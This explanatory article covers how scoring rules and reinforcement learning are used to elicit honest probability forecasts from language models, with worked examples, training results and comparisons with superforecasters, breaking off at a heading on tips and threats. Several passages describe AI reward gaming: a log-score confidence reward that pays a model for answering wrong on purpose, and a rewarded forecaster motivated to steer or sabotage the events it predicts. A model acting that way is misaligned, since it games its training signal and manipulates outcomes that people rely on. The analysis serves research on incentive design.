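# Do stakes matter when eliciting probabilities from AI systems?

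## What it means for a forecaster to have a stake

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1. Weather services and economists have made such forecasts for decades, and developers now train AI systems, mostly large language models, to make them about elections, prices and diplomacy. Eliciting a probability means getting a forecaster to state the number it actually holds. With people, the classic method is to pay them an amount that depends on both the forecast and the outcome. This method can also be applied to AI systems, although "payment" can then mean several things.

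Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 7,000 questions like this one, reworded from their paper *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*: will the United States suspend or end its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026? The model sees news articles published up to 15 January 2026 and answers with a probability, say 0.7.

The model could have a stake in that answer through a training reward. After the deadline, a program scores the 0.7 against the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make better-scoring answers more likely. Or it could have a stated stake, where the prompt includes a promised tip for an accurate forecast, a threatened penalty for a bad one, or a play-money bet, and the weights don't change. Or it could have an outside interest, meaning it gains something from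 the event itself. For example, an AI agent that manages a share portfolio and is judged on the returns has an outside interest if the portfolio includes an Indian textile exporter.

A forecaster's report is the probability it states, which may differ from what it believes. This distinction assumes that the forecaster has beliefs. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) make that assumption openly in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, where an AI system's reports can count as honest only if it has beliefs for them to match.

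### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts can be good in two separate ways. They are calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. They discriminate well if the events that happen get higher probabilities than the events that don't. Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions, and three of the events happen, all among the first five questions.

| Forecaster | Report on questions 1–5 (three happen) | Report on questions 6–10 (none happen) | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUC) | Mean Brier score |
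|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Informed | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Informed but too high | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

The calibration error is the average gap between what a forecaster reported and how often the events happened, taken over groups of similar reports. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher report than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the reports do not separate events that happened from those that did not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

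The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since three of the ten events it put at 0.3 did happen, but it is nearly useless to anyone who has to decide which of the ten to prepare for. Meteorologists know this problem from "climatological" forecasts, which repeat the historical record for the date. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that these forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, their word for how concentrated a forecast is. Calibration does not even require knowledge of the subject, since a randomised rule that uses only past outcomes can become nearly calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events.

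The last forecaster in the table has the opposite fault. It ranks the questions as well as the informed one but states the wrong numbers, and its Brier score is no better than the constant forecaster's, which always reports 0.3. A reader who knew its pattern of error could correct the numbers by reading 0.9 as 0.6 and 0.3 as 0. No reader could correct the constant forecaster this way, because its reports don't distinguish one question from another.

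Real forecasts often look like that last row. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. Rain followed about 7% of the forecasts below 0.2 and only about half of those at 0.8 or higher, so the forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones but overstated the chance of rain. When a stake changes an AI system's Brier score, it therefore matters whether calibration or discrimination changed. Always forecasting the base rate sets a useful minimum standard. In the test set of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the events happened, so a program that answered 0.285 to every question would have scored about 0.204.

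### Proper scoring rules

Brier complained that forecasters had learned to exploit the verification systems of the day. Studying how different forecasts would affect the score was often easier than studying the weather, and a forecaster might end up predicting something other than what he expected. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to do this.

A score with that property is now called a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is best when the report equals the forecaster's belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the forecaster no reason to lie or to tell the truth.

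To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, let the forecaster believe that the tariffs will go with probability 0.7, and let it report r. With probability 0.7 its penalty is (1 − r)², and with probability 0.3 it is r². The expected penalty is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero at r = 0.7 and positive everywhere else, so 0.7 is the best report. For a general belief p, the same algebra gives (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and the second is the penalty due to the event's uncertainty, which no report can reduce as long as the event's probability stays fixed.

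Squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r for reporting r. This falls as r rises, so the best report is 1. A forecaster with a belief of 0.51 would also report 1, and a reader could not tell it from one that was nearly certain. The best report under this linear score is always 0 or 1, and Brehmer and Gneiting list it as improper. It is still commonly used in machine learning, where it is called mean absolute error.

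The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. Its expected value is 0.7 log r + 0.3 log(1 − r), and setting the derivative 0.7/r − 0.3/(1 − r) to zero gives r = 0.7 again. Developers train language models to predict text by minimizing cross-entropy loss, which, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, is the negative of the log score, so the models are trained on this score long before anyone asks them for a forecast. The table below gives the expected result of four reports for a forecaster that believes 0.7.

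| Report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected linear penalty (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The same report is best under the Brier and log scores, but the penalties for error differ a good deal. A forecaster that reports a probability of 1 and is wrong loses 1 point under the Brier score and an infinite amount under the log score.

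There are infinitely many other proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery, building on earlier work by John McCarthy and Leonard Savage, show that, apart from some technical conditions, a score is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function, which is a curve that bends upwards like a bowl. On a graph of this curve, with the probability of the event running from 0 to 1 along the bottom, a report of r picks out the straight line that touches the curve at r. The line's height at the right-hand edge is the reward if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge is the reward if it does not. Its height at 0.7 is the expected reward of a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 and reports r. The curve lies above each of these lines except at the point where they touch, so the highest line at 0.7 is the one that touches the curve there. The forecaster therefore maximises its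 expected reward by reporting 0.7.

The curve −p(1 − p) produces the Brier score with its sign reversed, and p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) produces the log score. The converse of the theorem also holds. For any proper score, the best expected reward at each belief traces the upper edge of a family of straight lines, which is always convex. How sharply the curve bends at a given point determines how much a small misreport there lowers the expected reward. Designers can therefore choose a curve that bends most where they most want accuracy, and honest reports will still maximize expected reward.

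Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant scales the average loss from misreporting but doesn't change which report is best. If a forecaster who believes 0.7 loses 0.04 points on average by reporting 0.9, then at a thousand times the stake the average loss is 40 points, and 0.7 is the best report in both cases. Adding a fixed amount for each outcome doesn't change the best report either. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* gives the log score in this general form, with an arbitrary positive multiplier and an arbitrary constant for each outcome.

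A larger stake can still make a forecaster work harder. If a search would settle the tariff question, it would cut the expected Brier penalty from 0.21 to zero, so it is worth making when 0.21 times the stake exceeds the cost of searching. The computer scientist McCarthy studied this problem in 1956 and recalled it in a letter (McCarthy 1981). A client pays a weatherman, who can run experiments at his own expense, and wants him to run the ones the client would have chosen. McCarthy's solution amounted to "selling the weatherman our business", together with a fair side bet on the weather. For a language model, the equivalent of running experiments would be reasoning longer or searching more, so if larger stakes improve its forecasts at all, that is most likely how.

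### Four premises

The case for using scores to elicit honest forecasts is that, under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. The derivation of this result relied on four premises.

1. The forecaster maximises its expected score.
2. The score is proper.
3. The forecaster's report does not affect the outcome.
4. The forecaster has no other way to affect the outcome, and no outside interest in it.

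Even people may not maximise their expected score, because they are paid in money and may value the second thousand dollars less than the first. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that an expert does best to report their actual belief if the value they place on money is linear in the amount. If it is not, a scoring rule can distort the report even when the expert has no other stake in the event, though the distortion vanishes as the payments shrink towards zero. For example, suppose a person is paid one dollar minus the Brier penalty and values money by its square root. If their belief is 0.7, their best report is about 0.65, because the payment varies less when the report is closer to 0.5. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, found "complex distortions" of this kind in theory and in an experiment, and larger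 payments were one of the causes they examined.

AI systems raise a different doubt, because a stake may not matter to them. A training reward can work without the model wanting anything, because the updates favour whatever reports have scored well. Under a proper score, the reports that do best over many questions are those that match how often such events happen, given the information available. "Training models on how well their forecasts score" covers the evidence on whether training produces such reports in practice. There is more reason to doubt a stake that is only stated in the prompt. The model cannot spend a tip and its weights do not change, so nothing in the mathematics implies that the promise will have any effect. The experiments are in "Rewards, penalties and play-money bets described in the prompt".

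Properness can be checked with algebra, but it is easily lost when a score is turned into a reward. Forecasters often quote a skill score, which rescales the average score so that a reference forecast such as the base rate gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier skill score the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. A prize for first place does more harm, because a contestant in a large field can improve their chance of winning by making extreme reports, even though these usually lower their score. The section on training also compares several proper scores, which share the same best report but need not produce the same forecaster.

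McCarthy stated the premise about influence in his 1956 paper, assuming that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes the passage and observes that most later work relies on the same assumption. The assumption is harmless for the weather but may not be for tariffs. If importers trust the forecaster, a published 0.7 could lead them to postpone orders, which changes the pressure on both governments. The 0.7 in the derivation then depends on r, so the proof fails. An accurate report would have to be a fixed point, meaning one that is still right after its own effect is counted. "Forecasts that change the events they predict" covers what scoring rewards in that case.

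An outside interest in the outcome doesn't change a forecaster's best report if the forecaster is risk-neutral and nobody acts on the report. Suppose its portfolio gains 100 if the tariffs go, which it believes has probability 0.7. The portfolio adds 0.7 × 100 to its expected total whatever it reports, so the best report is still 0.7. This gain is the harmless constant in Boutilier's formula, and the conclusion agrees with the result of Kadane and colleagues for linear utility. A forecaster that dislikes risk, however, can under-report as insurance, since a lower report earns a better score if its shares do badly. A forecaster may also have a reason to misreport when somebody acts on the report. In Boutilier's example, a division head must estimate demand for a new product before the company commits research money. If the project would raise her standing, she has a reason to overstate demand.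 Boutilier's remedy is to compensate her for what she loses by being honest, but in general that guarantees an honest report only if the company knows her interests exactly.

If the forecaster can act on the event directly, the score itself gives it a reason to do so. After reporting 0.7, the forecaster faces a Brier penalty of 0.09 if the tariffs go and 0.49 if they stay. It is 0.40 better off if they go, as if it had placed a bet. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give the example of a company that runs an internal prediction market on whether a product will ship on time, which may give its staff a reason to sabotage the product. Multiplying the stake by a thousand doesn't change the best report, but it raises the 0.40 difference to 400. The section "Whether a rewarded forecaster would try to steer events" covers how larger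 stakes affect the motive to interfere.

Two kinds of design are meant to keep the rewards but remove the influence. One rewards the forecaster only when nobody reads its answer ("Counterfactual oracles: rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads"). The other asks for a separate forecast for each action that people might take in response ("Forecasts of what would follow from each decision").

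## Training models on how well their forecasts score

A model trained with a proper score on enough resolved questions should learn to report its probabilities honestly. But the result also depends on details of the training algorithm that the theory of scoring rules doesn't cover.

### From a resolved question to a change in the weights

Training requires questions whose outcomes the developers know but the model doesn't. Developers therefore pick a prediction date before the event resolved and show the model only evidence from before that date. Turtel and colleagues built 8,041 questions this way from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. They trained on 7,076 and kept 965 for testing. Each prompt contains the question, the rules for deciding the answer and summaries of recent articles. A separate program determined the outcomes from later articles without seeing the forecasts.

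Later information can still leak in, either through the evidence a model is given or through pre-training, if the text it first learned from already contained the outcome (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*). In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. To prevent such leaks, they dated every prediction in the test set after the last training question had resolved, and used OpenAI's o3 model to check the news items for facts that nobody could have known at the time. They also dropped test questions whose scheduled closing date had not yet arrived, even if they had already resolved. A question like "will X happen before June?" can resolve early only if X happens, so including early resolutions would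 have biased the test set towards yes.

Training then repeats one step many times. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, so its reasoning and final probability vary. Suppose four attempts at the tariff question give 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the tariffs are removed. With the sign of the Brier score reversed so that higher is better, the rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04. Subtracting their average, −0.135, leaves −0.115, −0.025, +0.045 and +0.095. In proportion to these numbers, the algorithm makes the two higher forecasts and the reasoning behind them more likely, and the two lower ones less likely. This method is a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Because it compares attempts at the same question, a forecast of a very uncertain event can still be reinforced if it scores better than the average attempt.

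If the true chance was 0.7, the update gave its biggest push to the wrong report, 0.8, because that was closest to what happened. Had the tariffs stayed, the four pushes would have been +0.185, +0.075, −0.055 and −0.205. Weighting the two cases by 0.7 and 0.3 gives average pushes of −0.025, +0.005, +0.015 and +0.005, so 0.7 gains the most in the long run. But its advantage is small compared with the swings on any single question, so this kind of training needs thousands of events. Repeating the same events doesn't help much. In the Polymarket experiment, the model saw each question once, in chronological order, because on a second pass it started to learn the outcomes themselves.

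### Why the rewards must not be rescaled

After subtracting the group average, standard GRPO divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps updates at a similar size from one question to the next. For forecasts, this division breaks properness. The table shows a group of two reports, 0.7 and 0.9, when the true probability is 0.7.

| | Report 0.7 | Report 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
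| Event happens (chance 0.7): Brier reward | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| after subtracting the average, −0.05 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| after dividing by the spread, 0.04 | −1 | +1 |
| Event does not happen (chance 0.3): Brier reward | −0.49 | −0.81 |
| after subtracting the average, −0.65 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| after dividing by the spread, 0.16 | +1 | −1 |
| Expected signal without division | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Expected signal with division | −0.4 | +0.4 |

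Under the plain Brier reward, the honest report has the lower expected loss, 0.21 against 0.25 for a report of 0.9. Dividing by the spread of the rewards reverses this, and the training signal then favours 0.9. The overconfident forecast scores slightly better most of the time and much worse some of the time, but the division makes the small gains and large shortfalls count the same, so only which report was closer to the outcome matters. Something similar happens in larger groups if the forecasts lie close together, because the spread of the rewards then shrinks in step with the differences between them. Reports drift towards 1 for any event more likely than not and towards 0 for the rest, as they would under the linear score.

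The drift occurs in real training runs. When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO on the Polymarket questions, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% were in those ranges, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. The team added penalties for this when they trained on about 100,000 more questions, which were generated automatically. A penalty on wording keeps the scoring rule proper as long as it doesn't depend on the stated probability.

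In the 2026 experiment, Turtel and colleagues left out the division for this reason. They also left out the KL penalty, a standard part of training that penalizes a model for moving far from the original model. If the original model's forecasts are too high, this penalty discourages the trained model from lowering them.

The test set contained 1,265 Polymarket questions. ReMax is a related algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group average.

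| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The small trained model outperformed o1, a leading model of the previous year, but did much worse than the market. Its forecasts still contained some information that the market price lacked. In a simulation that bought or sold one share on every question, the ReMax forecasts made a profit of $52 on an outlay of $433, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all of the ReMax profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

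### Confidence in the model's own answers

There is much more research on a related problem, in which a model answers a factual or mathematical question and then states how likely its answer is to be right. The usual training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence. The model therefore gets the same reward for a lucky guess made with full confidence as for a careful answer, and is penalised no more for an overconfident mistake than for a hesitant one.

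Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model got 63% of the test questions right. Its calibration error was 0.37, the same as its error rate, and its AUC (here the chance that a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one) was 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that claimed certainty every time would get the same calibration error and AUC.

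Their alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. If the model states confidence q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. When an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

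Using the log score for the second term can reward a model for giving a wrong answer on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with honest confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets exactly 0, because it receives neither a correctness bonus nor a confidence penalty. The deliberately wrong answer therefore scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the correctness bonus has to be at least as large as the biggest difference between the confidence penalty for a right answer and for a wrong one. That difference never exceeds 1 under the Brier score. It has no limit under the log score, although a bonus of about 6.9 would be enough if confidence were limited to between 0.001 and 0.999.

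The loophole exists because the model controls the event that it is forecasting. It can make "my answer is wrong" certain, so the premise that a forecaster has no way to affect the outcome fails inside a quiz. A model training on past tariffs has no such option, as the outcome was fixed before it answered. (Whether such training could still reward influence once the model is in use is a matter for "Whether a rewarded forecaster would try to steer events".)

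With the Brier term, the model was almost as accurate as before and far better calibrated. The right-hand columns show averages across six datasets that the model had not trained on.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUC | Calibration error, other datasets | AUC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
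| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR models also write out an analysis of what might be wrong with their answer, but this explains little of the improvement. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was just 0.09 without the analysis. On unfamiliar datasets, the RLCR model's error is still large, at 0.21.

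*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models with a Brier score without sampling confidence figures. Before a model writes a number from 0 to 100, it assigns a probability to each of the 101 options. The loss is the average squared error of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If an answer has a 66.7% chance of being right, the loss is lowest when all the weight is on 67. The method evidently works much better on some models than on others. After training on HotpotQA, calibration error on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model. Averaged over all five test sets, it fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen.

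### Reports that stay bunched at a few values

One likely reason is that the model rarely states low confidence to begin with. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to maths problems from three recent models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward reports that the model produces, so it can't reinforce a stated confidence of 0.3 if the model never gives one.

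They prove a version of this for simple cases. The push on each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model says 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.3 in the other 1%. The expected Brier reward is clearly higher for 0.3, but the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than if the two reports were equally common. Scoring every value at once, as ConfTuner does, doesn't solve this problem, because the same factor appears in the gradient of ConfTuner's loss.

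When Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUC did not rise. The model had shifted its reports among a few values it used often until they were about right on average. Accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier maths test to a harder one, while average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. A model like this is close to the constant forecaster described in the previous section.

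In their final benchmark results, however, the RLCR model had an average AUC of 0.82 across eight maths tests, up from 0.72 before training, so discrimination improved on at least some of them. Damani and colleagues also saw AUC rise when they started from a model without prior reasoning training. The bunching seems to limit the reward's benefit rather than cancel it.

The proposed fix, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the result for that answer (1 or 0), and the training set includes equal numbers of examples at every target value. The model learns to state low confidence on its wrong answers but doesn't learn to copy their reasoning. After CalibSFT, RLCR's calibration error on maths fell from 0.14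 to 0.09 and its AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions, the error fell from 0.31 to 0.18. Four other training methods also improved.

It also matters when the model states its confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that before reasoning, a model can only judge how likely it is to solve the problem, while afterwards it can also judge whether this attempt went well. The method asks for both estimates, and trains the early one on the success rate across attempts and the late one on the result of the single attempt. This cut the calibration error on a maths test by 52.5% compared with the best method that asks only once. Training the early estimate on single results would make the same report best on average, but the success rate is less noisy. Forecasts of world events can't be trained on a success rate, because nobody can rerun an election to find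 out how often a candidate wins.

### Five proper scores compared

Every proper score makes the same report best, so Turtel and colleagues tested whether it matters which one a developer uses. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, to forecast real events. They used the same questions, number of steps and settings for each copy, sampled eight forecasts per question, and changed only the reward.

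Three of the rewards were the log score, the Brier score and the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector (r, 1 − r), where r is the reported probability. The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), come from a family of scores in which the designer uses a weight curve w(q) to choose where along the probability scale accuracy matters most. A forecaster that believes the probability is p but reports r lowers its expected reward by the area under (q − p)w(q) between p and r. A flat curve gives the Brier score, up to a constant multiple. The Beta(2,8) curve puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and the Beta(8,8) curve puts nearly all of its weight near 0.5.

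All of these scores are strictly proper, but they can penalize errors of the same size very unevenly. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.15 when the belief is 0.05 carries the same expected penalty as reporting 0.55 when the belief is 0.45. Under Beta(8,8), the expected penalty for the second error is about 300 times as large as for the first. With unlimited training, a model would presumably correct both errors, but 200 steps of noisy updates give it almost no signal about the first.

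The log reward's penalty for a confident mistake is unlimited in theory, but the experimenters clipped all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limited the penalty to about 6.9 points.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Log score | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | −0.559 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | −0.513 | 454 |
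| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | −0.519 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | −0.527 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | −0.522 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | −0.554 | 2,692 |

Training on each of the five rewards improved the Brier score. The Brier-trained model improved by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031). The untrained model beat the base-rate score of 0.204 by 0.018, and the best trained models beat it by 0.039. Calibration changed much more than discrimination. The Beta(8,8) reward improved calibration least, which fits the fact that it puts little weight on low probabilities, since most of the events in the test did not happen.

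The last column is relevant to McCarthy's idea that a larger reward would make a forecaster do more research. These models couldn't search, but some reasoned for longer. The longer reasoning doesn't seem to be what improved the forecasts. The log-trained model matched the best Brier score while writing less than the untrained model, and the Beta(8,8) model wrote four times as much as the untrained model but came last among the five.

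#### Bias, information and noise

Forecasts with similar Brier scores can have different kinds of error. To separate them, Turtel and colleagues used a method that Satopää, one of the team, had developed earlier with Tetlock and others. Adding 0.1 to every forecast would be bias, and moving forecasts up and down at random would be noise. Information is the part of the variation that tracks the outcomes, with forecasts higher for events that happen than for events that don't. The method estimates all three by fitting a statistical model with normally distributed hidden variables, so they don't add up exactly to the observed change in score. The table gives each component's contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score.

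| Training reward | From less bias | From less noise | From more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

Under every reward, more than half of the estimated gain came from removing bias. The untrained model's forecasts were too high, and training lowered them. Beyond that, the log reward mostly made forecasts steadier, and the Brier reward mostly made them more informative.

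Each row comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be luck. The appendix reports three runs with different random seeds for each of the log and Brier rewards. Across these runs, the Brier-trained models no longer have an advantage in discrimination, as the mean AUC is 0.7395 for both rewards. The log-trained models have a very slightly better Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and a lower mean calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), although one log run was worse calibrated than one of the Brier runs.

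Across the seeds, Brier training did still give more informative but noisier forecasts than log training. These two effects can cancel out in ranking events, which would explain the equal AUCs. A user who can average several forecasts might prefer Brier training, since averaging removes noise, while a user who acts on a single forecast might prefer log training. In the original runs, taking the median of five forecasts brought the Brier-trained model to 0.161 and the log-trained one to 0.163. This difference is small and comes from one pair of runs, on one base model and one set of questions.

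### Whether recalibration would do as well

If training mainly lowers forecasts that are too high, a developer may be able to get the same result with fewer resources. The developer could leave the model unchanged, collect its forecasts on a few thousand resolved questions, and fit a curve that converts each forecast into the frequency with which events given that forecast happened. Turtel and colleagues did not run this comparison in 2025 or 2026, but we can estimate its result from the published numbers for the five-score experiment.

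If every forecast in a group of similar forecasts is shifted by the gap between the group's average forecast and the observed frequency, the group's mean squared error falls by exactly the square of that gap. The calibration error is the average gap across groups, and the average of the squared gaps is at least the square of this error. The untrained model's calibration error was 0.110, so these shifts would lower its mean squared error by at least 0.110², or 0.012. This is more than half of the 0.021 reduction from training on the Brier reward.

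Averaging forecasts also requires no training. The median of five untrained forecasts scored 0.179, and correcting its calibration error of 0.107 would bring it to 0.167 or lower. Single forecasts from the best trained models scored 0.165. The corrected score is somewhat optimistic because the correction uses the test outcomes, and a curve fitted to earlier questions would do a little worse. The trained models would also gain from averaging and correction, so they would keep a lead of perhaps 0.01. But it seems that averaging and recalibration could have produced a good part of the headline improvement without training.

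Recalibration can't improve discrimination. A rising curve never changes the order of the forecasts, so recalibration would have left the AUC at 0.725, whereas training raised it to about 0.74. Recalibration also can't fix a model that reports 100% confidence in everything, like the one Damani and colleagues trained on correctness alone, because the curve would only turn every 100% into 63%.

The researchers also tried a stronger correction than a curve for that model, training a second language model to read each answer and judge whether it was right. On HotpotQA this classifier came close to RLCR. On maths problems it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.78, against 0.67 for RLCR), and both had a calibration error of 0.10. RLCR did better on unfamiliar kinds of question, whether the training had used HotpotQA or maths. This suggests that a correction learned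 afterwards is most likely to fail when the questions change, as they tend to in forecasting.

### AI forecasters and human experts in late 2026

The best AI forecasters are now about level with the best people on short-term questions with clear answers. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench is a running comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. In an earlier round, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected at the time that the best models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

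AI systems likely matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above them on questions taken from prediction markets.

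This result should be discounted a little, because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024 and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for questions they never saw. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest, but the Institute lists the same caveat. Superforecasters also still led on market questions as recently as April 2026, with 80.3 points to the nearest AI system's 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

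Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants get the current market price with each question, so a high score may owe a lot to that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster had clearly beaten the market price by August, after accounting for the number of forecasters tested (527). Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI systems with people who forecast at the same time, which avoids the problem of the old baseline. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. People still took the top four individual places.

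De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, and AI systems held five of the top ten positions. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised systems equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind.

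It is hard to tell how much of this comes from training on scores. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that most of these systems are general models inside a program that breaks up the question, searches for evidence and combines several forecasts. Cassi's system is similar. Torchcast, whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary table in July, uses its own trained models alongside commercial ones, but the leaderboard scores only the finished system.

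## Rewards, penalties and play-money bets described in the prompt

Most people who use an AI forecaster cannot retrain it, but they can describe a stake in the prompt. That stake exists only in the prompt, so any effect has to come from the words.

Describing a stake in the prompt could still affect a model's answers. A stake can give the model a goal. If the prompt says that a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses ten, a model that follows instructions can work out that it should decline to answer when it is unsure, whether or not points motivate it. A stake can also change the format of the answer. A model that has to bet must give a number of coins as well as a yes or no, and that number may reflect its confidence. Finally, a stake may cue a style of text. Language models learn from human writing, where an offer of $1,000 may tend to come before careful work, but a model could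 just as easily imitate the tone of a gambling story.

### Tips and threats

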